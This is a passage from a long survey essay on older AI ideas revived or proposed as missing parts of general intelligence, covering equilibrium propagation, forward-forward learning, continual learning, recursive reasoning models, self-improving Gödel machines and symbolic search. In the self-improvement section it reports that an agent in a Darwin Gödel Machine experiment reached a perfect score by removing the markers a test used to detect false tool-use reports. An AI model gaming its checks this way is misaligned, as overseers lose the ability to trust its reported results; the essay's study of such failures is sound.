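where h_k is the activity of layer k and f_k(h_{k−1}) is what the layer below predicts for it. Equilibrium propagation, which Scellier and Bengio published in 2017, can train such a network. Like the Boltzmann machine, it compares two states. The network first settles into the state with the lowest energy. It then settles again with a small extra term, β times the output error, that pulls the output towards the right answer. The difference between the energy's slopes in the two states, divided by β, approximates the gradient.

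Suppose a network has one weight, w = 2, the input is 3 and the right answer is 9. The energy is ½(h − 3w)², so the output h settles at 6. Adding half the squared error, multiplied by β = 0.1, moves h to 6.273. The slope of the original energy with respect to w is then −0.273 × 3 = −0.82. Dividing by β gives a gradient estimate of −8.2, compared with the exact value of −9. Pushing the output both toward and away from the right answer and comparing the results gives a closer estimate, −9.1.

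*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) used this two-sided version to train a ten-layer network. The network's five best guesses missed the right label for 13.23 per cent of the test images, compared with 12.20 per cent under backpropagation. Neither equilibrium propagation nor predictive coding had worked on full-size ImageNet before. The older way of training predictive coding networks, which fixes the output instead of nudging it, had done equally well on a smaller dataset but fell behind on a harder one.

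Predictive coding networks also usually perform worse beyond about seven layers because the error stays near the output, according to Salvatori and Forasassi's *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026). They connected a few layers in a loop and let the activity circulate. Their language model has 8.7 million parameters, and V4-Pro is about 180,000 times as large. On Wikipedia text, their model had a perplexity of 110.8, compared with 112.6 for the same looped network trained with a different gradient method. They did not compare it with an ordinary transformer. *PotentialEP* (2026) applied equilibrium propagation to models that generate small images.

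Analogue hardware is the main reason to pursue equilibrium propagation, because a physical circuit settles by itself, while a graphics processor has to simulate that settling. However, Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether predictive coding networks would run efficiently on such hardware.

Hinton's forward-forward algorithm of 2022 also borrows from the Boltzmann machine. Each layer learns separately to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones, such as an image with the wrong label. The strength of the response, called goodness, is the sum of the squared activities. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) applied a variant to ImageNet, which classified 51.6 per cent of images correctly. *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu, 2026) reached 73.0 per cent on an easier version with 100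 classes. Allowing backpropagation within blocks of four layers raised this to 84.0 per cent, still 3.6 points short of full backpropagation.

In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, Chen (2026) found that the gap between forward-forward and backpropagation grew from 2.4 points with 10 classes to 5.9 with 100. On artificial data, the gap shrank as the number of classes increased. Chen also disputes the claim that forward-forward saves memory. Backpropagation used 4.2 gigabytes when it processed each batch in smaller pieces, while forward-forward used 7.9 and was slower. Jiang and colleagues reported that their block version halved memory use, but they compared it with standard backpropagation, not the version that splits batches.

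Less radical alternatives to backpropagation have progressed much further. In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) split language models with up to 2 billion parameters into two or four blocks and passed no gradient between them. Each block learned to predict the next token through a shared copy of the final output layer. After 15 billion tokens, the models' average accuracy was within one point of that of models trained with full backpropagation. With four blocks, the relative gap in perplexity fell from 11.2 per cent at 340 million parameters to 6.1 per cent at 2 billion. But the method did not eliminate backpropagation, which each block still used internally, over 6 or 12 layers.

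### Many proposals in one codebase

Each of these cases involved different tasks and competing methods. Narang, Chung and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They added dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in the same code, using a baseline with 223 million parameters and keeping the training settings fixed. Most changes did not meaningfully improve the model. The exceptions included gated activation functions, now standard in many models, and mixture of experts. Product key memory, a large lookup table, also helped but ran at a fourteenth of the baseline's speed in their code.

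Poor settings could have hurt some proposals' results. Narang and colleagues tried 25 other configurations of one proposal, the Universal Transformer, and none matched the baseline. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues later got mostly similar results in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), which compared 19 newer changes to the Transformer with a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. Only two improved the average score on 12 benchmarks by enough to pass a strict statistical test, and one of them failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

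A useful idea can also fail such a test. Hyper-connections scored about 2 points below the baseline and failed to train at the larger size, but Zhao and colleagues had left out part of the original design because their shared code did not support it. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with a constrained version of hyper-connections.

### Why there is no success rate

The table sorts the revivals by what their largest tests support.

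| Idea | Largest or best-known test | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer pretraining with Boltzmann machines | Digits and speech, until about 2012 | Refuted at scale; direct training won |
| Capsules, as designed in 2017 | 60% on ImageNet, with a later variant | Refuted at scale; some niche uses |
| Forward-forward | 52% on ImageNet | Far behind on images; untested on large language models |
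| Memory with learned writing | Route and story puzzles, 2016 | Not tested at scale |
| Predictive coding, equilibrium propagation | ImageNet; language with 8.7 million parameters | Not tested at scale on language |
| Spiking networks | 76 billion parameters, by conversion | Special hardware; little large-scale training from scratch |

The untested ideas may still work at scale. Several ideas that later succeeded, including mixture of experts, fast weights and learned world models, were also untested at scale in 2012. Equilibrium propagation is only nine years old, and successful ideas waited much longer on average. But the lack of a large test is not evidence in an idea's favour, since small trials may have given researchers good reasons not to run one.

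The 50 per cent success rate implied by the six successes and the six rows above is meaningless, because both lists consist of well-known cases. Six successes would be a rate of 6 per cent if researchers have retried 100 comparable proposals, or 0.6 per cent if they have retried 1,000. Nobody has compiled the full list, and companies rarely publish failed trials. It is also unclear what counts as one idea, since the histories of fast weights and attention overlap.

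For the controlled tests, we do know how many changes were tried. Zhao and colleagues counted about five meaningful improvements among the more than 40 changes in the 2021 test, and two among the 19 in their own. But those were recent changes to a design that already worked, and their inventors had already reported gains. The success rate for proposals from the 1980s and 1990s could be much lower, or higher for those that lacked only computing power.

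## Which older ideas are proposed as missing parts of general intelligence?

Researchers who think today's models lack something essential often look for it in work from before 2005. They say that current models stop learning after training, plan poorly over long spans, use too few reasoning steps, can't redesign themselves and handle explicit rules unreliably. Older work offers a proposal for each of these gaps. Most have been tested only on a small scale, and language models have since narrowed several of the gaps by other means.

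### Learning during use

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve 1, and then on the 17 that involve 2. After a single pass through the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. Researchers now call this problem catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights is enough to show the cause. Suppose it multiplies its two inputs by the weights 1 and 1 and adds the results, so it correctly outputs 2 for the inputs (1, 1). It is then trained only to output 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Only the first weight affects this case, so gradient descent raises it to 3, and the output for (1, 1) becomes 4. The weights 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, and gradient descent finds them if training alternates between the two cases. The network could therefore have fit both cases, but it lost the first because training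 no longer included it.

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued in 1995 that the brain uses two complementary learning systems to keep new learning from overwriting old knowledge. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, in a pattern that overlaps little with those of other experiences. It then replays the experience to the cortex, which learns slowly from a mixture of new and old material. Programs can imitate this by storing old examples and mixing them into later training, but they have to keep the examples and use extra computation to relearn old material.

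Networks that train for a long time on changing data also gradually lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and others demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They gave a network 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet photograph. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent at the end, about the level of a network with no hidden layers.

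Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running estimate of each hidden unit's usefulness:

u ← η u + (1 − η) · |h| · Σ |w_out|

Here h is the unit's output, w_out is its outgoing weights, and η, just below 1, sets how slowly the estimate changes. The method periodically replaces the least useful unit with a new one that has random incoming weights. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it does not change the network's output, and the method protects it from replacement for a while. If the method replaces one unit in 10,000 per step, a layer of 1,000 units gets a new one every ten steps. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn.

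In July 2026 Sutton, who designed Dyna, and his former student Khurram Javed launched a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the two founders, summarises Sutton's view that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published evidence doesn't establish this, because the 2024 experiments measured how well a network learned the current task, not how much it remembered of earlier ones. Ordinary gradient descent can still overwrite the units that the method keeps. Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood, who like Sutton worked at the University of Alberta, came closer to preventing forgetting the same year. Their method, which they tested on small networks, estimates the usefulness of each weight rather than each unit, and makes smaller changes to the useful weights.

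Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, according to Nichols (2026) in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. By comparison, a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor can draw 700 watts. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton calls existing methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas.

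Google researchers have taken a route closer to fast weights, which Irie and Gershman describe as adding a new timescale for learning. The memory in Titans, a 2025 design by Ali Behrouz and others, is a small network M that trains itself while the model reads:

S_t = η S_{t−1} − θ ∇‖M(k_t) − v_t‖²
M_t = (1 − α) M_{t−1} + S_t

For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, and the memory takes a gradient step (∇ is the gradient) towards returning v for k. A token that the memory predicts badly produces a larger gradient, so it changes the memory more. S carries part of earlier steps forward, and α makes old content fade. If the memory M is a single matrix and η is zero, this is almost the same as Gated DeltaNet.

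Behrouz and others generalised the idea later in 2025 under the name Nested Learning. In a trained transformer, the stored text changes with every token while the weights stay fixed. Their model, Hope, adds blocks of weights that change at intermediate rates, some often and others rarely. At 1.3 billion parameters, it predicted text better than a transformer and slightly better than Titans. Good prediction does not show that a model could learn a job over several months.

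Those who think current methods are enough say that a model can take notes instead of changing its weights. The best test of this so far is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the ARC Prize foundation. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to learn each game by playing it. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games, the company changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed its history when it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game where no leading model had passed the first level on the official setup. With the new settings, Sol completed all six levels.

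Later models did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a September score of 62.7 per cent for a model that could carry forward whatever notes it chose to keep. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. These models learned the games without changes to their weights.

Notes clearly work when the lesson is a handful of rules and the task is short. Sutton and Javed object that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent must constantly update its approximations. They call this the big world hypothesis. A game with a few levels does not test it. Testing it would take a job in which a model had to spend months building a skill that it could not write down on a few pages.

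### Planning over long spans

Hierarchical reinforcement learning tries to let programs plan above the level of individual actions, as a person planning a trip thinks about getting to the airport rather than about each step. In 1993 Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton described a hierarchy of managers that set goals for the level below. The most influential version is the option, which Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option, such as "walk to the door", consists of a set of states where it can start, a rule for choosing actions and a condition for stopping.

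An option saves planning effort if the program also has a model of its outcome. Suppose the goal is 24 moves away, the last move earns a reward of 1, and each move of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. If the program plans with single moves, information about the reward travels back one square per round of updates, so it takes 24 rounds to reach the start. With three options of eight moves each, it takes three rounds. The value at the start is 0.9^23, or about 0.09, either way. The program also chains three predictions instead of 24, so errors have fewer chances to compound. Hafner points out that current world models lack this kind of shortcut.

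In the 1999 experiments, people chose the options. Finding good ones automatically has proved much harder. A 2017 method, the option-critic, learned options by gradient descent, but training tended to end with options that each lasted a single move, or with one option that handled the whole task.

OaK (for "options and knowledge"), the design that Oak Lab is named after, is Sutton's answer to this problem. He set it out in a talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*. The agent creates its own abstractions in five steps, which a household robot can illustrate:

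1. It constructs a new feature from existing ones, such as "holding a full cup".
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of where the option leads and what reward it collects on the way.
5. It plans with that model.

The results then show which features are useful, and the agent builds further features on those. All parts learn continually, and every weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. Learning a separate step size for each weight goes back to the 1988 method by Robert Jacobs, which Sutton adapted in 1992 for learning from one example at a time.

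OaK, Sutton's solution for long-range planning, is still a proposal. According to The Decoder, he considers it out of reach until algorithms can learn continually and stably without forgetting.

Language models plan with abstractions that people have already put into words. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed, a game that takes a person dozens of hours. The web is full of Pokémon guides, so this is weaker evidence than success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though those games are much shorter. Neither result shows whether a model could invent useful abstractions for a long activity that nobody has described, which is what OaK is meant to do.

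### Repeated computation before an answer

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard. In 1987 Luis Almeida and Fernando Pineda independently published a way to train networks that keep computing until their state stops changing. The final state z satisfies

z = f(z, x)

where x is the input. For instance, let f = 0.5z + wx, with w = 1 and x = 1. Starting from 0, the state goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and settles at 2. At the fixed point, z = 2w, so its slope with respect to w is 2. The network can calculate this slope from the final state alone, without storing the steps that led there. Deep equilibrium models revived the method in 2019.

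The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and others published in 2025, made repeated computation popular again. It has 27 million parameters and two networks, one of which updates its state more often than the other. It learned to solve hard puzzles from about 1,000 examples. HRM's training uses a shortcut that backpropagates through only the last update of each network. In the example above, this kind of shortcut would treat the old z as a constant and give a slope of 1 instead of 2. The shortcut also assumes the state has settled.

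In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) found that HRM's state was unlikely to have settled after so few updates. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) doesn't assume that it settles. A single two-layer network keeps a current answer y and a scratchpad z. In each cycle, it updates z six times using the puzzle, y and z, then updates y once using z. After three cycles, training compares the answer with the solution and backpropagates through all of the last cycle. This process runs for up to 16 rounds, each starting with the y and z from the previous round.

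On very hard Sudoku puzzles, TRM solved 87.4 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent for HRM. When trained with a shortcut like HRM's, it solved only 56.5 per cent, so training through the whole cycle accounted for most of the improvement. Forcing the state to settle at a true fixed point made the results worse. So did adding layers or a mixture of experts, probably because 1,000 puzzles are too few to train a larger model.

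These models drew attention mainly for their results on two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle in these tests shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The table gives scores on the public puzzles. All the models in it learned only from puzzles, not from web text.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
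|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network of HRM's size | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Fixed-point reasoner (2026) | 47.5% | 6.2% |
| Simpler TRM (2026) | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Universal Reasoning Model (2025) | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Small transformer without recursion | 44% | 7% |

The figures for the 2025–26 successors come from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* by Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026). They point out that the Universal Reasoning Model has twice as many layers as their model and was trained for twice as long.

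Several analyses of the ARC scores suggest that recursion contributed fairly little to them. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested HRM's parts separately. According to the main figures, cited by Jolicoeur-Martineau, the two-level hierarchy raised accuracy only from 35.7 to 39.0 per cent, whereas training the model to improve its answer over several rounds raised it from 19 to 39 per cent. Poggio Lab also describes a comparison in which a single network running repeatedly did about as well at Sudoku as HRM's two networks.

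Even the repetition mattered little for TRM after training. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a published copy of the model that scored 40 per cent. After the first step, 38.25 per cent of its answers were already correct. The official procedure also runs the model on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with colours swapped or grids rotated, and takes the most common answer. Without this vote, the model scored 29.25 per cent.

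TRM also receives a learned code that identifies each puzzle. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced these codes with blank or random ones, the score fell to zero. The code may let the model retrieve a stored solution method, though they did not look inside the model to check. Either way, TRM probably could not solve a new puzzle without a code prepared in advance.

The result in the last row of the table is the most direct challenge to the case for recursion. For *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles' examples in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Like TRM, the model has a learned code for each puzzle, but it has no recursive loop, and it matched TRM on both tests. Good use of the examples seems to explain much of the performance that people had credited to recursion.

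Sudoku gives recursion better support. The model by Glass and colleagues replaces TRM's answer and scratchpad with one state, each entry of which is a running average:

s ← (1 − a) s + a · f(s, x)

The rate a ranges from 1, for entries that keep only the latest result, down to 1/49, for entries that hold over half their old content after 30 updates. The model reads its answer only from the slower half. Networks with several speeds are also an older idea, and Glass and colleagues cite examples from 2007 and 2014. Without the averaging, the model solved over 99 per cent of its training puzzles but only 55 per cent of new ones. With averaging, accuracy on new puzzles rose with the number of rounds allowed, from 85.1 per cent for 8 rounds to 91.2 for 16 and 96.7 for 64.

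More rounds probably help with Sudoku because filling one cell restricts what can go in the next. They don't guarantee careful reasoning, since a model can also get stuck on a wrong answer. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) raised HRM's Sudoku accuracy from 54.5 to 96.9 per cent by combining several modifications.

Loops have also worked in language models of moderate size. Ouro, which ByteDance and others released in October 2025, runs the same stack of layers up to four times per token. Versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many tests. Looping therefore saves memory but not computation, because each pass takes as much arithmetic as a new set of layers would.

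The usual reply is that language models already repeat their computation when they reason in writing. The model runs through all its layers again for every token it writes, and the text serves as its scratchpad. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, more than ten times TRM's score. Astra had vastly more training data, so this does not show that written reasoning works better for a given amount of data. But it suggests that looped layers are a way to make models smaller rather than a necessary part of them.

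### Self-improvement

In the early 1990s Schmidhuber described recurrent networks that could change all their own weights, including the ones that determine how the weights change. His Gödel machine of 2003 applied the same principle to programs in general. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with a description of its own code, its hardware and its goal, along with assumptions about its environment, all written as axioms.
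2. While it works on ordinary tasks, part of it searches for proofs.
3. It looks for a proof that replacing some part of its code now would lead to more future reward than keeping the code and searching on.
4. If it finds one, it makes the change, which can affect any part of it, including the proof search.

The proof must account for the option of waiting for something better, so every change is the best available according to the axioms. But useful changes rarely come with proofs. Nobody can write down axioms about the world complete enough to prove, for example, that a new search tool will make a program better at fixing bugs. Kurt Gödel also showed in 1931 that some true statements have no proof in a given system, so the machine may have to ignore a real improvement.

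The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and others presented in 2025, tests changes to its code instead of requiring proof that they will help. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it write a change to its own code. The system then tests the changed agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Weaker agents stay in the archive because later changes may build on them. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent. On a second set of tasks, in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

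A successor from Schmidhuber's group, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), changed how the system picks the agent to modify. An agent's own score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would perform, so the new system estimates an agent's potential from the results of all its descendants. If agent A scores 40 per cent but its descendants average 35, and agent B scores 35 but its descendants average 45, the system favours B.

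Dropping the proof requirement made self-improvement practical, but the system now optimises a test score, which it can raise by cheating. In one experiment, Zhang and others used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false reports. A Gödel machine could also cheat if its axioms described the goal badly, but it could not accept a change just because it did well on a few samples.

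In both of the newer systems, the language model's weights stay fixed. The agents improve only the program around the model, such as its editing tools and how it checks its work. This is much less than Schmidhuber proposed, and it depends on a model that people trained by other means.

Better models might bring some of the proof requirement back. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks of points and lines. Such a program could probably also prove that rewritten code gives the same results with fewer operations, so finding proofs is less of an obstacle than it was in 2003. But describing the real world in axioms is as hard as ever, so proof may be useful for speeding up code but not for deciding which abilities a system should acquire.

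### Symbols and search

Before neural networks became dominant, most AI programs worked with explicit symbols and rules. One branch of that work, program induction, looks for a short program that explains a set of examples. Ray Solomonoff formalized it in 1964 by giving every program that reproduces the data a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits. A 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. Finding these programs is difficult because the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit.

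A neural network can help with program synthesis by suggesting which programs to try. Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning alone would not be enough for the ARC puzzles, which François Chollet created in 2019.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which tests how far one can get without a neural network. Hand-written pattern matchers look for basic relations in the grids, such as movement or equal counts, and suggest pieces of a program. An evolutionary search alters and combines candidate programs, all human-readable, and favours those that are both short and accurate. The search keeps many candidates, so it produces a range of answers with estimated probabilities.

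AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the 120 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the equivalent of solving 16, at a cost of 0.0035 cents per puzzle. TRM scored 7.8 per cent. According to ARC Prize, the best three entries in the 2025 contest scored 24.0, 16.5 and 12.6 per cent, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Those scores are for private puzzles, so the comparison is rough. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with the winning entry, a neural network, and got 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, which suggests that the two solve partly different puzzles.

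By the end of 2026, these scores were far from the best. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, and Faisal reports that four contest teams exceeded 85 per cent on the private puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen's entry with 91.25 per cent. AlexNot shows that symbolic search can solve some of these puzzles very cheaply, but not that it can solve most of them. Case and Danger see their program as an argument for hybrids rather than for a return to purely symbolic AI.

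The strongest evidence for hybrids comes from the games of ARC-AGI-3. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Schema, in which a language model first identifies which parts of the screen are objects. It writes the rules of the game as a program, checks whether the program reproduces everything that has happened so far, and corrects it if not. It then plans its moves inside the program, which serves as a world model made of code instead of weights.

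With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, compared with 13.33 per cent for the same weights on the standard setup. This result is slightly inflated, because the team used a higher reasoning setting to rerun every game with a score below 80 and kept the better score. Part of the gain may also come from better memory, since keeping the model's earlier reasoning had tripled Sol's score without any prescribed program, but the remaining difference is large.

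GPT-6 Astra then did something similar without being told to. ARC Prize found that the model's notes amounted to a compact symbolic model of each game, with abbreviations for positions, lengths and controls. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that networks need symbols, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026).

Both sides can claim this result. Astra solved the games by building and using explicit symbols, as Marcus and Chollet had said a successful system would. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody built a separate symbolic component into the model. If training alone can produce this behaviour, networks can learn to use symbols without engineers adding a component for it. Marcus says the key question is how robust the skill is, and he expects problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, where a model can't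 easily check its rules against what happens next.

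## Are the ideas needed for general intelligence already published?

No older proposal has yet supplied a missing part of AGI, and people disagree about whether any part is missing. Some expect to find much of what AGI needs in old papers, others think researchers still have to invent it, and a few say current methods already suffice.

### Much of it is in print

John Carmack, a co-founder of the video game company id Software, left Meta at the end of 2022 to work on AGI. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, an interview from early 2023, he says the field feels "a half-dozen more insights" away from matching biological intelligence. He suspects that some work from the 1970s to the 1990s failed only because researchers had to run it on one-megahertz computers. He gives about a 60 per cent chance of "clear signs of life" by 2030, meaning a program that most people would recognise as intelligent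 and conscious.

Carmack said only that a few useful insights might be in old papers, not that all six were. Human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, and he attributes only about 40 megabytes of that to the brain. He therefore expects the core program for AGI to be only a few tens of thousands of lines long, though a program that short can still be very hard to find.

A bolder version of this view is that every idea AGI needs may already be published, but nobody has yet noticed the separate ideas, combined them and made them work. Schmidhuber comes close to this view, since he dates the foundations of modern AI to 1990 and 1991 and expects AGI to need something like a recurrent network. But his dates are for AI that already exists, so they could be right even if AGI needs something new.

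The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought that little theory was missing. In the comments on *Brains and backprop*, a LessWrong post from 2018, a reader recalls him saying that the number of missing insights was "plausibly zero or one" and that the field had not had a major one since the 1980s. Christiano then made the claim more precise, saying he found it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, would come close to that year's best results within three years.

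Progress after 2012 suggests that this is too optimistic. AlexNet had shown by then that graphics processors made deep networks practical, but the field, with far more than 20 people, still took three years to arrive at residual connections and five to arrive at the transformer.

### Something new is needed

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview that AI was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. Like Carmack, he thinks researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to demonstrate them convincingly. In his view, computers are now big enough, but ideas are scarce.

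In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, listed long-term memory and hierarchical planning among the abilities that AI still lacked. He also wanted a system that could invent a game like Go or propose a scientific hypothesis, not just play the game or test the hypothesis. Even so, he thought AGI was probably three to five years away. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a solution proposed by an internal model to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Even if the proof holds up, it would not show that the model can pose its own questions, as Hassabis wanted, because people had posed this one.

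Two founders of AGI research also think something is missing. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Joscha Bach, who says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, have read less and learn better. Ben Goertzel says that GPT-6 Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

François Chollet's view is harder to classify. He argued in 2024 that deep learning had to be combined with program synthesis. Both techniques are decades old, so only the combination would be new.

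The same ambiguity affects the best-known survey. In a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of 475 respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Respondents could have given that answer whether they expected the solution to come from a forgotten 1991 paper or from an entirely new theory. They also had not seen the models of 2026, and researchers' forecasts can change quickly. In a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

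### Nothing essential is missing

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The society lists uneven results for Astra, which scored 97.6 per cent on a set of research-level mathematics problems but 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, warns that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is AGI.

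Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks the first large language models were already AGI. In Musser's article, he treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so the early language models count as general even though they were clumsy, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. By that definition, the ideas needed for AGI had been published by about 2020. If AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, it is not yet known whether the necessary ideas have been published.

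If Brockman is right, all the necessary ideas exist, but some may be unpublished, since OpenAI does not disclose how it builds its best models.

### The argument from past revivals

The case for expecting the missing parts in old papers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The main parts of today's largest models were in print for decades before they worked at scale.
2. They had to wait because computers were slow and datasets small, not because the proposals were incomplete.
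3. The parts AGI still needs are like them in this respect.
4. Therefore, the parts AGI still needs are probably in print.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what counts as the same idea. All six revived ideas share at least a principle with an early proposal, but only three share an equation. The standard matters because precursors are easy to find in hindsight, especially vague ones. For example, the 1987 proposal that a network should learn at two speeds resembles linear attention, Hope's blocks of weights and arguably HRM's two networks.

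Suppose each vague proposal in the literature matches 1 in 50 of the methods that researchers might later invent. With 200 such proposals, a new method has a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^200) of matching at least one, even if its inventors used none of them. If such vague matches count, the ideas needed for general intelligence have almost certainly been published, but knowing this doesn't help researchers develop them.

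A strict standard would make the conclusion useful but much less likely to be true. If each of Carmack's six insights independently had a one-in-two chance of being in print as an equation, the chance that all six were in print would be 1 in 64. One in two is generous, because the figure comes from a list of ideas chosen for having precursors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also relies on compression schemes and an optimiser from the 2020s.

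The biggest recent advance outside that list, models that reason in writing, combines an old idea with a new one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the shift to these models and the later phases of training. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, and Ronald Williams published a basic formula for it in 1992. Having a language model write out its reasoning only became common in the 2020s.

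Premise 2 is at best half true, because simply enlarging the 2003 language model closed only about a quarter of its gap to the transformer.

There is no direct evidence for premise 3, and there is one reason to doubt it. Researchers have had powerful hardware for more than a decade and a strong incentive to look through old papers. They have probably found the easiest successes, so the ideas that remain dormant are likely to be worse on average than those of 1991.

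### Picking six ideas out of a thousand

Even if all the missing ideas are already published, researchers still have to identify them. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose there are 1,000 dormant ideas and six of them are needed. If each of the six improves a model on its own, researchers can test the ideas one at a time and need at most 1,000 trials.

Small trials make mistakes, though. Suppose a trial passes a right idea 80 per cent of the time and a useless one 5 per cent of the time. On average, 4.8 of the six right ideas and about 50 useless ones would pass, so fewer than one in ten of the ideas that pass would be right. Researchers would then need about 55 large runs to test them, and would probably still be missing at least one right idea, because the chance that all six pass is 0.8^6, or 26 per cent.

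The search is hopeless if the ideas work only in combination, because there are about 1.4 quadrillion ways to choose six ideas from 1,000, and 29 million ways to choose six from the 55 survivors. Only some of the revived ideas have needed others to work. Mixture of experts lowered the loss by itself once the model was large enough, but a 16-layer version of the 2003 language model worked well only with both residual connections and the Adam optimiser.

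In a second version of Christiano's thought experiment, the students could ask one yes-or-no question a month, such as whether to explore a certain approach. Christiano thought this would make them more likely than not to succeed. Ten answers that each halve a list can pick out one idea from 1,000, so 36 months of answers would identify three. That is far too little information to explain a new theory, but it would save years of work on the wrong ideas.

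### More decades, or no more waiting

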